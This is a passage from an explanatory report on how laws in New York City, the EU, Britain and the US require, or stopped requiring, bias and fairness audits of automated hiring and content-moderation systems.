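One of the clearest requirements is in New York City, where employers have had to publish a yearly independent audit of some automated hiring software since July 2023. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The ratio doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were qualified.

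The law lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and it doesn't require them to report results by age, disability or language. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. It couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply.

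The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative test data and document how accurate each system is for the specific groups it is meant for. For hiring and lending, these duties start in December 2027. Developers will have to give the documentation to regulators only on request, so rejected applicants may never see it. The act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, which eases the conflict between privacy and measurement. It requires some developers of general-purpose models to document test results, but not separately for each language.

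Sabadin and colleagues want the risk assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act already require to report both missed abuse and over-blocking for each language. In their test, a keyword filter flagged no harmless messages in Hindi written in Latin letters, the lowest false-alarm rate of any language. But it also missed all of the hateful ones, because its Hindi word list was in a different script. Assessments that reported only false alarms would have made Hindi speakers look the best served.

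Group labels can mislead regulators too. In the celebrity photos that Raji and colleagues used, the lighter-skinned women were on average 32 years old and the darker-skinned men were 41. A difference between those groups might therefore be due to age instead of sex or skin tone. The law should require auditors to check such explanations, not just fill in a table with fixed categories.

### US federal policy since 2025

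The US government has moved away from requiring fairness tests. In 2024, the Biden administration told federal agencies to check whether AI that affected people's rights had unequal effects on different groups. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. That April, his administration issued instructions that kept the requirement to test high-impact AI before use but dropped the detailed rules on equity. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to make it a low priority to enforce rules against practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Evidence of such effects usually comes from comparing results by group.

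In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risks. A separate order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false answers.

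These orders reduce the legal risk for companies that don't test their products by group, but none of them forbids such testing, and state and city rules can still require it unless a court or Congress overrides them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration chose to continue with self-regulation in September 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The audits could include tests in Hausa or for caste prejudice if the companies and their auditors chose to add them.
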